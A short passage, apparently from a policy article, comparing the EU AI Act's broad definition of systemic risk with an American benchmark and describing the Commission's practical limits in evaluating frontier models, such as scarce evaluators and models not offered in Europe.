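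Europe's definition is also much wider than the American benchmark. The code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Because the definition covers fundamental rights, the Commission could in principle investigate large-scale discrimination under the same power.

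The Commission needs skilled evaluators to use its legal power, and it has to find them in the same small market as everyone else. It also has no power over models that their developers do not offer in Europe. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5.1 was still unavailable outside the United States in September 2026. A European evaluator with every right to inspect such a model might have to wait until the American government let the model leave the country.
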